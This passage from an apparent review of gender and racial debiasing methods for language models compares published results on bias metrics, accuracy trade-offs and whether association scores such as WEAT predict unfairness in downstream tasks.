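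In *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in newer models with up to 70 billion weights. Their benchmark pairs questions about stereotypes with questions about Japanese culture. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki are a man and a woman, and the question is which of them is female. If the only other information is that Suzuki hit Sato, the right answer is "unknown". If the model is told instead that Sato celebrated the festival Shichi-go-san at ages three and seven, the answer is Sato, because boys celebrate it at five.

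One study tested four prompts meant to reduce bias on ten models. When a prompt lowered the bias score, accuracy on the cultural questions tended to fall too, with a correlation of 0.61 between the two changes. The correlation between changes in the bias score and changes in accuracy on a test of general common sense was only 0.03. Fine-tuning one of the models on questions about other kinds of bias also lowered both bias and cultural accuracy. However, "unknown" is always the right answer to the bias questions and rarely to the cultural ones, so a model that simply answered "unknown" more often would show the same pattern.

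### Can debiasing leave performance intact?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, argue that it can, provided that training changes only the embedding table. They split a model's gender bias into a part caused by faulty embeddings and a part caused by the layers, and blame the usual loss of performance on changes to the layers. Their method has three steps:

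1. For each occupation, use GPT-2 to generate 500 neutral openings such as "The nurse said that", after which "he" and "she" are both reasonably likely.
2. Adjust only the occupation's row in the embedding table until the two pronouns are about equally likely.
3. Penalise the squared distance between the new row and the old one, so that the word keeps its meaning.

The table compares the resulting perplexities with those of two other methods: the repeated projections from *Null It Out* and a loss that equalises the probabilities of gendered words.

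| GPT-2 size | Original | Repeated projections | Equalising loss | Embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.2 | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁴⁶ | 26.3 |
| Medium | 18.5 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10³² | 36.9 |
| Large | 16.4 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 16.5 |
| Extra large | 14.8 | 17.7 | 15.5 | 15.0 |

Changing only the embeddings did little harm to three models but doubled the medium model's perplexity, which contradicts the claim that it is harmless. Liu and colleagues prove that the two parts of the bias can be written as separate terms, but not that layers trained with the old embeddings work equally well with new ones. Editing a token's embedding also affects every word that contains the token, and GPT-2 uses the same final token for "jeweler" and "entertainer". The debiasing was also incomplete, since the two largest models still had effect sizes of 1.09 and 1.03 on the SEAT test of names, careers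 and families.

A perplexity of 10¹⁶ suggests a failed run or a programming error more than a normal effect of debiasing. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so random guessing would give a perplexity of about 50,000. A figure far above that means the model gave the correct tokens much lower probabilities, on average, than random guessing would. Yet after fine-tuning, the small model with repeated projections had a GLUE average of 73.06, compared with 73.01 for the original. A good GLUE average therefore doesn't show that a debiased model can still generate text.

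### Eight methods on BERT

*FairLangProc* compares eight debiasing methods on BERT, fine-tuned separately for each GLUE task. The method closest to an association penalty adds the distance between the vectors of paired words, such as "he" and "she", to the loss. The bias measure is the WEAT effect size for the association of gender with maths and arts. The published WEAT averages keep the signs of the effect sizes, so stereotyped and reversed associations cancel, but the last column of the table ignores them. The third column leaves out STS-B and WNLI, two tasks with unusual results.

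| Method | GLUE average | Without STS-B and WNLI | WEAT, with signs | WEAT, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 81.0 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Gender-swapped text | 77.5 | 81.3 | 0.127 | 0.151 |
| More weight on hard examples | 76.3 | 78.8 | 0.073 | 0.092 |
| Distance between paired words | 74.6 | 80.9 | 0.117 | 0.203 |
| Penalty for narrow attention | 78.8 | 80.8 | 0.049 | 0.247 |
| Small added layers, swapped text | 76.7 | 80.7 | 0.121 | 0.223 |
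| Most weights frozen, swapped text | 76.7 | 78.6 | 0.044 | 0.086 |
| Rescaled attention | 74.8 | 78.3 | 0.095 | 0.204 |
| Separate, removable weight changes | 76.5 | 81.7 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

(The paper prints −0.127 for gender-swapped text, but the nine scores average +0.127.)

The entire drop in GLUE score under the distance penalty comes from STS-B, where the score fell from 87.9 to 55.4. In this task, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and a model that treats "man" and "woman" alike may struggle to tell "A man is cooking" from "A woman is cooking". The method with removable weight changes also pulls male and female words together, and STS-B was the only task on which it did worse than ordinary BERT. That fits the explanation, but STS-B is also the only task that requires a numerical score, so the penalty may instead have been too strong for the different training loss used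 there.

*FairLangProc* recommends the penalty for narrow attention, which had the best GLUE average and nearly the lowest signed WEAT average. Both advantages are doubtful, because the GLUE gain comes from WNLI, which has only 71 items, and the average absolute WEAT score did not fall. The two methods that reduced the absolute score most lost more than two points on the GLUE tasks other than WNLI, which suggests a trade-off between reducing bias and preserving accuracy. But ordinary BERT's WEAT score ranged from 0.005 to 0.704 depending on the task, and the paper describes the comparison as a proof of concept that needs repeated runs.

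### Truthfulness and knowledge

Models that generate text can lose abilities that GLUE does not test. *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning* (Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues, 2025) applied existing debiasing methods to GPT-2, Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights) and Llama-2 (7 billion). It tested knowledge with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

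They conclude that debiasing harms smaller models more. In subjects such as law, history and psychology, performance declined in 76 per cent of the comparisons for GPT-2, 67 per cent for Phi-2 and 57 per cent for Llama-2. But GPT-2 answered only 10.5 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before debiasing. Most questions have ten options, so it was close to guessing and had little knowledge to lose. When they combined knowledge, truthfulness and summarising, Phi-2, the middle-sized model, declined most often, in 81 per cent of the comparisons, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-2 and 44 per cent for Llama-2.

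The damage was clearest in Phi-2. Training on text with swapped gender terms lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 24.6 to 22.8 per cent and its psychology score from 44.0 to 38.9 per cent. Its truthfulness also fell, both on multiple-choice questions and when another language model judged its answers. Llama-2 had the largest fall in judged truthfulness, from 80.4 to 39.5 after training on text with swapped racial terms, but its multiple-choice score barely changed.

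Some of the apparent improvements came from models that no longer produced usable text. After one method removed a gender direction from GPT-2's sentence vectors, the model's judged truthfulness rose from 35.4 to 56.8, but 95 per cent of its continuations on a separate test were repetitive. With one set of debiasing instructions, Phi-2 had a toxicity score of zero because every continuation was empty. Reading some of the output along with the scores helps catch such failures.

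Other work suggests that the effect depends heavily on the debiasing method. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) found that three ways of fine-tuning chat models on examples or preferences hardly changed their scores on reading, reasoning and truthfulness, while directly editing the weights lowered those scores. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports changes of only 0.2 to 1.42 points in the language modelling score for its own method, and significant falls for most of the methods it was compared with. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods on ten models and found that debiasing harmed larger models less. This is stronger evidence for an effect of model size than a comparison of three models, though none of the four methods was an association penalty.

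### Small models as a test bed

Measuring how much a debiasing penalty used in pretraining reduces accuracy and language ability normally means training a full model for every setting. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested whether models that need less computing could be used instead. BabyLMs learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters by age 13. Training one took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

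The researchers first applied existing methods to BERT and two BabyLMs, measuring bias with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and performance with tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. Among the fine-tuning methods, a debiasing loss reduced bias the most but also harmed performance the most, even though it includes a term that discourages changes to weights important for earlier learning. This loss trains the model to work out whom a pronoun refers to while neutralising stereotypes, rather than applying a WEAT penalty.

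A debiasing method could lower a model's bias score merely by damaging the model. Across 16 standard models, those with better language performance also had higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.75. Trhlik and colleagues controlled for this in their pretraining experiments. Adding gender-swapped sentences made the training text 59 per cent longer, slowed learning and clearly reduced bias. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates harmed performance equally but reduced bias only a little. The swapping therefore accounted for most of the fall in bias, while the loss of performance came from the repetition.

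In the same study, debiasing with repeated projections improved a BabyLM that had overfitted after 1,500 passes through its training text, but harmed one trained for only 20 passes.

The changes in BabyLM, which needs less compute, had a correlation of 0.981 with those in BERT. This figure somewhat overstates the similarity, because the statistic combines the bias and performance changes in whatever proportions give the closest match, and the comparison covers only a few methods. It is still sensible to rule out bad formulas and values of λ on a small model before testing the rest on the full model, as the researchers advise.

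### Choosing λ from a curve of bias against accuracy

A developer can choose λ by plotting bias against accuracy for several values of λ, including zero, using a bias test that the penalty does not target. The plot should include a separate accuracy figure for text about the affected groups. The invented results below show why.

| λ | Bias score | Accuracy, all items | Accuracy, items about the groups |
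|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 84.1 | 82.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 83.0 | 79.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 80.5 | 72.0 |

The setting λ = 0.3 can be discarded because λ = 0.1 is better in every column. *FairPOT* (2025), which deals with fairness in general classifiers, recommends discarding such settings and leaving the choice among the rest to whoever has to weigh fairness against accuracy. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) selects the fairest setting that keeps at least 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Applied to all items, this rule requires an accuracy of 79.8 and selects λ = 1.0, although accuracy on items about the groups drops by 11 points at that setting. Applied only to those items, it requires 78.9 and selects λ = 0.1.

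*Fair Enough* (2023) describes another rule, which picks the model closest to an ideal point with perfect accuracy and perfect fairness. The choice depends on how the developer scales the two axes. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) calculates the area under each method's curve to compare whole methods instead of single models. It selects the settings on validation data and calculates the area on separate test data, so a setting gains no advantage from doing well by luck on the validation data.

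The range of weights tested has to be wide. *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization* (2023) tried weights from 0 to 8 and settled on 2, whereas *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) chose 0.0001 for an occupation classifier because accuracy was clearly lower at 0.001. Results may also improve and then worsen as the weight increases. Korkmaz and colleagues added their own loss to GPT-2 to make its summaries less toxic and more faithful to the source. At a weight of 1, the summaries were slightly more toxic and less faithful than the original model's. Both measures were best at 4, and toxicity was highest at 16. Testing only 1 and 16 would have suggested that the method made summaries more toxic.

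If repeated runs at two neighbouring values give overlapping bias scores, the smaller λ is the safer choice, because it changes the model less.

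## Whether lower association scores change behaviour on tasks

A curve of bias against accuracy is useful only if a lower bias score means the finished system treats people more equally. Some researchers test this by building many models with different levels of measured bias and checking whether unfairness on a task rises and falls with the score. Others debias a model, fine-tune it for a task and compare its errors with those of one that was not debiased.

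### Static vectors in coreference and hate speech systems

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared WEAT with task bias across hundreds of trained models. They worked in four steps:

1. Train word2vec or fastText vectors on Wikipedia or Twitter text and calculate the WEAT effect size.
2. Change the amount of bias. One method removes up to 5 per cent of the training text, choosing sentences that fit the stereotype to lower the bias, or sentences that contradict it to raise the bias. The other edits the finished vectors, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst".
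3. Train a system that uses the vectors but cannot change them, and measure the gap in its performance between groups.
4. Repeat with other amounts of bias and correlate the effect size with the gap.

One system resolved coreference, meaning it worked out which words refer to the same person. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers measured gaps in precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

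Only the coreference system with word2vec vectors showed a clear link between WEAT and unfairness on the task, with a moderate positive correlation for both precision and recall. There was none with fastText, perhaps because it builds word vectors from shared fragments, which makes the effect of an edit hard to predict. In English hate speech detection, the recall gap rose as WEAT rose when the researchers had edited finished vectors, but fell as WEAT rose when they had changed the training text, so the two patterns cancelled out. The direction of the unfairness also depended on the vectors. Before any editing, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, and 4 points lower with word2vec.

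The Spanish systems showed no positive correlation overall. The researchers first had to fix the Spanish WEAT lists, because nearly all the science and arts nouns, such as "ciencia" and "novela", were grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, whatever stereotypes the text contains.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that developers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. But in most of their comparisons, WEAT and the task tested different stereotypes. Their coreference test, WinoBias, pairs sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" with versions that use "she". A biased system is more accurate at working out whom the pronoun refers to when the pronoun fits the stereotype. These sentences are about jobs, while two of the three WEAT tests are about school subjects.

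Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, therefore took the WEAT words from each task's own data. For coreference they used the job titles in WinoBias with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech they used words typical of hateful tweets, of harmless tweets and of the groups concerned. They produced 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias. The table shows the rank correlation between WEAT and the gap in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The columns for the standard word lists show a range because each row covers three WEAT tests.

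| Task | word2vec, matched lists | word2vec, standard lists | fastText, matched lists | fastText, standard lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, answer depends on meaning | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
| Coreference, grammar gives the answer | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech, gender | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.03 | −0.23 | −0.03 to −0.01 |

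WEAT predicts the coreference gap well with matched lists, but it hardly predicts the hate speech gap with either kind of list. Across precision, recall and F1, only one of the 12 hate speech correlations with matched lists had a p-value below 0.05.

However, Katô and Miyao used each set of lists both to compute WEAT and to choose which vectors to edit, so matching the lists changed both the measure and the edits. In the runs with standard lists, they edited the vectors of words for careers, families, science and the arts, and may have left those of many job titles almost unchanged. The coreference gap would then have varied little, leaving little for WEAT to predict. The 45 sets of vectors also range from debiased to deliberately over-biased, so WEAT may be worse at ranking models that differ only slightly.

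The contrast between the tasks makes sense because a coreference system has to link a pronoun to a job title, which is close to what the matched WEAT measures, whereas a hate speech detector has to judge a whole tweet. A hateful word does not make a tweet hateful if the writer is condemning the word. Even in coreference, treatment was still unequal at a WEAT score of zero, with an F1 gap of about 0.1.

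### Contextual vectors and recoverable gender

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, first reduced bias on a task and then examined the vectors. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to resolve coreference and to predict people's occupations from short online biographies, using either the original training data or a version altered to reduce bias.

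The researchers measured the vectors with CEAT and with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict gender from them. The probe receives the gender labels in growing batches and predicts the rest. The sooner it predicts well, the less information is needed to record the remaining labels. Compression is the factor by which the vectors shorten that record, so higher compression means gender is easier to recover.

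In the table, task bias for occupations is a correlation across occupations. It is high when the model recognises women better than men in mostly female occupations and men better than women in mostly male ones. For coreference, task bias is the F1 gap on WinoBias, in points. The last column shows the bias after the researchers froze the language model, discarded the final classification layer and trained a new one on the original data.

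| Task and training data | CEAT | Compression | Task bias | Task bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, original | 0.22 | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Occupations, balanced by removing examples | 0.22 | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Occupations, balanced by repeating examples | 0.29 | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Occupations, first names and gendered words removed | 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
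| Coreference, original | 0.35 | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Coreference, names removed | 0.31 | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Coreference, gender-swapped copies added | 0.27 | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Coreference, names removed and copies added | 0.25 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

Removing examples to balance the biographies more than halved the task bias, but most of it returned when the classification layer was replaced. The language model still encoded gender information, and only the old layer had learned not to use it. In another run, the researchers trained only a classification layer on balanced data, leaving RoBERTa's vectors unchanged. Task bias was 0.15, so an intrinsic score can stay the same while a system becomes much fairer.

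Compression predicted task bias better than CEAT did. In coreference, compression explained 82 per cent of the variation in the WinoBias gap, compared with 25 per cent for CEAT. After retraining, compression explained 71 per cent and CEAT less than 1 per cent. For occupations, CEAT explained at most 8 per cent of the variation in any of nine bias measures, while compression explained up to 35 per cent before retraining and up to 57 per cent afterwards.

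Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as an indicator of gender bias, but a model with low compression can still show bias on the task. Removing names and gendered words from the biographies lowered compression to 1.70, the lowest in the occupation task, yet task bias was still 0.70. After retraining, that model's task bias was no lower than that of the model with a compression of 3.57.

### The same measure on different data

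Compression had an advantage over CEAT because the researchers ran the probe on the task's own test data and CEAT on unrelated text. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) tested how much this matters. On the biographies, compression and one measure of bias in occupation prediction had an r² of 0.567. When the probe used vectors from WinoBias sentences, r² fell to 0.025, although the task and its bias measure were the same. The experiment did not include an association test, but the same problem could affect SEAT and CEAT, which usually draw on templates or Reddit comments that have even less to do with biographies.

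Changing the test data can also reverse a result. In the original biographies, the more women an occupation had, the more precision favoured women (a correlation of 0.71). After Orgad and Belinkov balanced the test set by removing examples, the correlation was −0.89. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of female nurses and 80 per cent of male nurses, and mistakes 5 per cent of other women and 2 per cent of other men for nurses. If 10 per cent of the women and 2 per cent of the men are nurses, its precision is 67 per cent for women and 45 per cent for men. If 5 per cent of each group are nurses, its precision is 49 per cent for women and 68 per cent for men.

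| Test set | Women: right / wrong "nurse" labels | Precision, women | Men: right / wrong "nurse" labels | Precision, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 female and 10 male nurses, 900 others of each gender | 90 / 45 | 0.67 | 8 / 18 | 0.31 |
| 10 nurses and 900 others of each gender | 9 / 45 | 0.17 | 8 / 18 | 0.31 |

Both rows use the same classifier, but precision is higher for women in the first row and for men in the second. The recall gap is 10 points in both rows because recall does not depend on how many nurses of each gender the test set contains.

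### Debiasing before fine-tuning

The closest test of whether an association penalty makes the final system fairer is by Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?* They debiased BERT-large and ALBERT-large in three ways, including Kaneko and Bollegala's hidden-layer penalty, and then fine-tuned the models to predict 14 occupations from biographies.

The table gives the results for BERT-large. The probe learned to separate words such as "she" and "he", and was then tested on assigning words such as "nurse" and "engineer" to their stereotypical gender. The last column is the gap in recall between women and men, with its margin of error.

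| Debiasing method | SEAT effect size | Log-probability score | Probe accuracy | Recall gap on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% | 0.135 ± 0.03 |
| Hidden-layer penalty | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% | 0.140 ± 0.03 |
| Gender direction removed from sentence vectors | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% | 0.132 ± 0.02 |
| Pretraining on gender-swapped text | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.132 ± 0.02 |

The penalty cut the SEAT score by 84 per cent, while the log-probability score rose by about a quarter and the recall gap hardly changed. The results for ALBERT-large were similar, with SEAT falling from 1.72 to 0.24 and the recall gap moving from 0.138 to 0.137. The margins of error allow for a small improvement, but the penalty clearly did not halve the gap.

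Tokpo and colleagues also changed the task's training data by adding copies of the biographies with the gendered words and names swapped. The recall gap of ordinary BERT-large then fell to 0.122. This drop is also within the margin of error, although they count it as a significant improvement. A second task, detecting toxic comments, provides better evidence. Swapping reduced the gap in false alarms between comments about women and men from 0.118 to 0.065. With the hidden-layer penalty, the gap was 0.128.

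The researchers also measured how much the model's prediction changed when they swapped the gender in a biography. The average change in probability was 0.051 for both ordinary BERT-large and the model with the hidden-layer penalty. It was 0.008 after training on swapped biographies and 0.007 after removing the gender direction from sentence vectors. Removing the gender direction therefore made predictions much less sensitive to stated gender without narrowing the recall gap. Men's and women's biographies also differ in other ways that the swap doesn't change.

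Steed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about debiasing before fine-tuning. They attribute most of the variation in task bias to associations in the fine-tuning data. Tokpo and colleagues object that one of the methods Steed and colleagues tested edits the model's output vectors, which can lower the log-probability score without changing the associations inside the layers. The bias this method seemed to remove before fine-tuning may therefore have remained in the model.

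Pretraining also affects behaviour on tasks. Steed and colleagues found that changing word co-occurrence in the fine-tuning data alone was ineffective at reducing bias in a pretrained model, so a developer cannot assume that cleaning this data will be enough.

Debiasing can survive fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tunes a model on one or more tasks with a bias-reducing objective, then replaces the classification layer and fine-tunes the model on a new task without that objective. It reports that the benefit can carry over, based on experiments on hate speech, toxicity, occupation prediction and coreference. The first stage reduces bias in a task, so the result does not show that an association penalty would transfer equally well.

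### How the task's data brings bias back

In the biography dataset, 15 per cent of software engineers are women. Suppose that 60 per cent of the teachers are women, that the dataset contains as many teachers as software engineers, and that one biography fits both jobs equally well apart from the person's gender. The best estimate of the probability that this person is a software engineer is then

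- for a woman, 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.60) = 20 per cent
- for a man, 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.40) = 68 per cent

A model that uses gender in this way has a lower loss than one that ignores it. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore rewards the stereotype, even if the starting model had an association score of zero. The biography usually indicates gender with "she" or "he", which the model has to tell apart.

Fine-tuning can also amplify a weak gender signal that remains after debiasing. In BERT-large, removing the gender direction cut the probe's average confidence from 0.20 to 0.02 above an even guess, but its accuracy fell only from 78 to 76 per cent. Most words were still on the stereotypical side, but closer to an even guess. A classification layer can give this weak signal a larger weight.

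### Why association and fair performance can be independent

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard argued in 2023 that there is no reason to expect a model's associations about a group to go together with its performance for that group. Associations depend largely on what the training text says about the group, while performance depends largely on how well the model has learned the language that the group's members use. A developer can change either without changing the other.

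A model can have equal associations for two groups and still misread one group's dialect. It can also understand both dialects equally well and have a strongly biased association score. This may happen when the two groups write equal amounts of the training text, but much of that text repeats a stereotype about one of them. Lowering the score would not narrow a gap in error rates between the groups, because the rates were already equal.

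The argument shows that association scores can be independent of behaviour on a task, but they may not be for every task. In coreference, the system uses the association between a job and a gender as a clue, which is why the matched WEAT predicted its errors. Before choosing a penalty, a developer can ask how the association would lead to a wrong answer in the product. If there is no plausible way it could, lowering the score is unlikely to help.

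### Text generation and recruitment

People now often use chat models without fine-tuning them for a single task, so the comparison is between a short bias test and the text that users request. Lum and colleagues made this comparison for three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Flan-PaLM. The short tests used WinoBias questions and the probability of male and female words after phrases such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a profile of an imaginary product user, and an exercise for people learning English. The researchers covered 40 occupations and generated each text 30 times with Llama-2 and 64 times with Flan-PaLM.

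The researchers scored the results for stereotyping, for distance from an equal split between men and women, and for a general lean towards men. On all three short tests, the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 was the least biased of the three sizes. In the realistic tasks it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories is weak evidence of a good result for user profiles.

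The study tested too few models to rule out a moderate correlation. It also compared ordinary models with each other rather than one model before and after debiasing, and its short tests used word probabilities instead of vectors. It does show that a model's rank on a standard test is a poor basis for choosing the least biased model for a particular use.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment*, studied six newer models with 3 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Each model played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate. Half of the 40 job advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

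| Candidate | Competitive wording | Collaborative wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

The difference was significant for women but not for men, and the paper describes it as a penalty for women. But women scored only 0.13 points below men with competitive wording and 0.42 points above them with collaborative wording, so most of the gender difference was a preference for women in collaborative jobs. This preference also fits a stereotype, but a developer would need to correct it differently from a penalty.

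Consistent with the ratings, WEAT placed competitive advertisements closer to male words than collaborative ones, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. These scores came from two separate embedding models, so they cannot show that the associations caused the ratings. The behaviour also changed with the model's role. When the models played job seekers and rated their own interest, women's scores were nearly the same for both kinds of wording, at 8.35 and 8.47. A single association score for the advertisements could not have predicted both results.

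The race results were further from what a simple association would suggest. With wording about diversity and equal opportunity, the recruiter models scored White candidates 7.16 and Black candidates 8.45. With wording about tradition and "cultural fit", the scores were 6.16 and 6.25. Reducing an association between White names and pleasant words would not obviously correct either pattern. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested no debiasing method, and they listed no experience or qualifications for the candidates, which probably made the models rely more on gender and race.

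### The order of checks for a debiasing claim

A claim that a penalty has worked can fail at several points, and the cheap checks can come first:

1. **New words.** Recalculate the targeted score with names and attribute words that the penalty did not use. If only the listed words have changed, the later checks are unlikely to show a benefit. WEAT's dependence on word choice is a reason to use more than one new list.
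2. **A static and a contextual measure.** Test the same stereotype in the embedding table and in sentences, with at least one measure based on word probabilities.
3. **A probe for residual bias.** Train a new classifier to recover gender from the debiased model's vectors, using text from the intended task.
4. **The task.** Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, or give it realistic prompts if it will go into use without fine-tuning. Measure the harm that motivated the work. Orgad and Belinkov recommend a balanced test set and either several bias measures or a stated reason for choosing one. Accuracy on text about the affected groups belongs here as well.
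5. **Several seeds.** Train the models with and without the penalty from the same set of random starting points, and run every check on all of them.

Before looking at the results, the developer should also decide how large an improvement has to be to matter. The table below contains invented results for a penalty on associating gender with careers. The developer, who wanted to halve the recall gap, trained five pairs of models and fine-tuned them on biographies. The last column gives 95 per cent ranges for the average difference within pairs.

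| Check (invented results) | Without penalty | With penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the word scores, listed words | 0.080 | 0.008 | −0.072 (−0.078 to −0.066) |
| Average size of the word scores, new words | 0.075 | 0.048 | −0.027 (−0.036 to −0.018) |
| Log-probability score in sentences, new words | 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.09) |
| Accuracy of a gender probe on biographies | 78% | 75% | −3 points (−5 to −1) |
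| Recall gap between women and men | 13.5 points | 13.1 points | −0.4 points (−1.9 to 1.1) |
| Accuracy on biographies | 84.0% | 83.8% | −0.2 points (−0.5 to 0.1) |

The penalty weakened the static association, and part of the effect extended to new words, whose scores fell by 36 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the original words. Its effect in sentences is unclear, since the range includes both a fall of nearly a quarter and a rise of a tenth. Gender is still easy to recover from the vectors.

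The penalty missed its goal on the task. Halving the gap would have required a fall of 6.75 points, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 2 points. The penalty may still have had some effect, and the data do not cover other tasks or groups or show why the gap remained. The developer could test whether the biographies brought the gap back by fine-tuning the same five pairs on a balanced version of them. If the gap then shrank equally with and without the penalty, the improvement would come from the balanced data, and the penalty would be unnecessary for this task.

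## Training objectives that act on predictions in context

A vector penalty constrains vectors inside the model, but the layers above them can still produce a stereotyped prediction. Developers can instead penalise the model's stereotyped predictions in a sentence, or train it to treat two versions of a sentence alike. The gradient then reaches every weight that contributed to the result. The improvement may still be limited to the kinds of sentences and questions used in training.

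### Equalising the probabilities of paired words

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019) introduced a penalty like the equalising term that Garimella and colleagues later used on BERT. They added it at every position in the training text:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × average of |ln( P(female word) / P(male word) )|

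Suppose that after "The nurse said that", the model gives "she" a probability of 0.30 and "he" 0.10. This pair adds ln(0.30/0.10), or 1.10, to the loss. If the probabilities after "My sister said that" are 0.30 and 0.03, the pair adds ln(0.30/0.03), or 2.30. Here the loss penalises a correct inference about twice as heavily as a stereotype. For future work, Qian and colleagues suggest a version that takes context into account.

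They trained LSTMs on about 8 million tokens of Daily Mail articles and compared their loss function with Bordia and Bowman's projection penalty. Of the two template measures in the table, the first compares the probabilities of gendered words in sentences such as "The doctor is a man", and the second compares the probabilities of job words in sentences such as "He is a doctor".

| Training | Bias in embeddings | Gendered word after a job | Job after a gendered word | Bias in generated text | Perplexity |
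|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.528 | 1.447 | 97.8 | 0.282 | 117.8 |
| Projection penalty | 0.373 | 1.861 | 108.7 | 0.329 | 114.4 |
| Gender-swapped text added | 0.268 | 0.703 | 56.8 | 0.149 | 118.0 |
| Equalising loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.111 | 9.3 | 0.245 | 118.6 |
| Equalising loss, λ = 1 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 0.153 | 121.0 |
| Equalising loss, λ = 0.5, and swapped text | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.2 | 0.145 | 118.0 |

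The projection penalty lowered bias in the embeddings by 29 per cent, but all three contextual measures rose. This is a better test of static penalties than the RoBERTa experiment, whose sentences were about emotions, because the embedding measure and both template measures concern occupations. However, each setting has only one reported result. A cruder measure of the generated text, which doesn't correct for how often each gender appears, fell from 0.531 to 0.381 under the projection penalty.

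The equalising loss did much better, but its results also vary with the test. At λ = 0.01, it cut both template measures by more than 90 per cent but bias in the generated text by only 13 per cent. The first template measure is nearly the same as the penalty, so its fall is unsurprising.

The near-zero embedding score may be a warning sign. The easiest way for a model to give "he" and "she" the same probability in every sentence is to give them the same output vector. If the model also uses that vector as its input embedding, it can no longer distinguish the two words. The experiment included no sentences like the one about the sister, where the model should give "she" a higher probability. Perplexity rose by only 2.7 per cent, but pronouns are a small share of the text, so this kind of damage would hardly affect it.

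### Training on gender-swapped sentences

He, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *MABEL*, avoided this problem by comparing each sentence with its own gender-swapped copy. "My sister said that she was late" becomes "My brother said that he was late", and the model can keep the agreement between noun and pronoun in both. They used about 134,000 pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, and trained BERT further in four steps:

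1. Swap the gendered words in both sentences of each pair.
2. Move each sentence's vector towards the vector of the sentence it implies, and away from those of unrelated sentences. This is the contrastive loss.
3. Penalise the squared difference between the cosine of the original pair and the cosine of the swapped pair. This is the alignment loss.
4. Keep training the model to predict hidden words, so that it doesn't lose its language ability.

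total loss = 0.95 × contrastive loss + 0.05 × alignment loss + 0.1 × word-prediction loss

If the original pair has a cosine similarity of 0.80 and the swapped pair has one of 0.70, the alignment loss is 0.01. The loss acts on vectors, but they represent varied whole sentences, and the method needs no list of stereotyped words.

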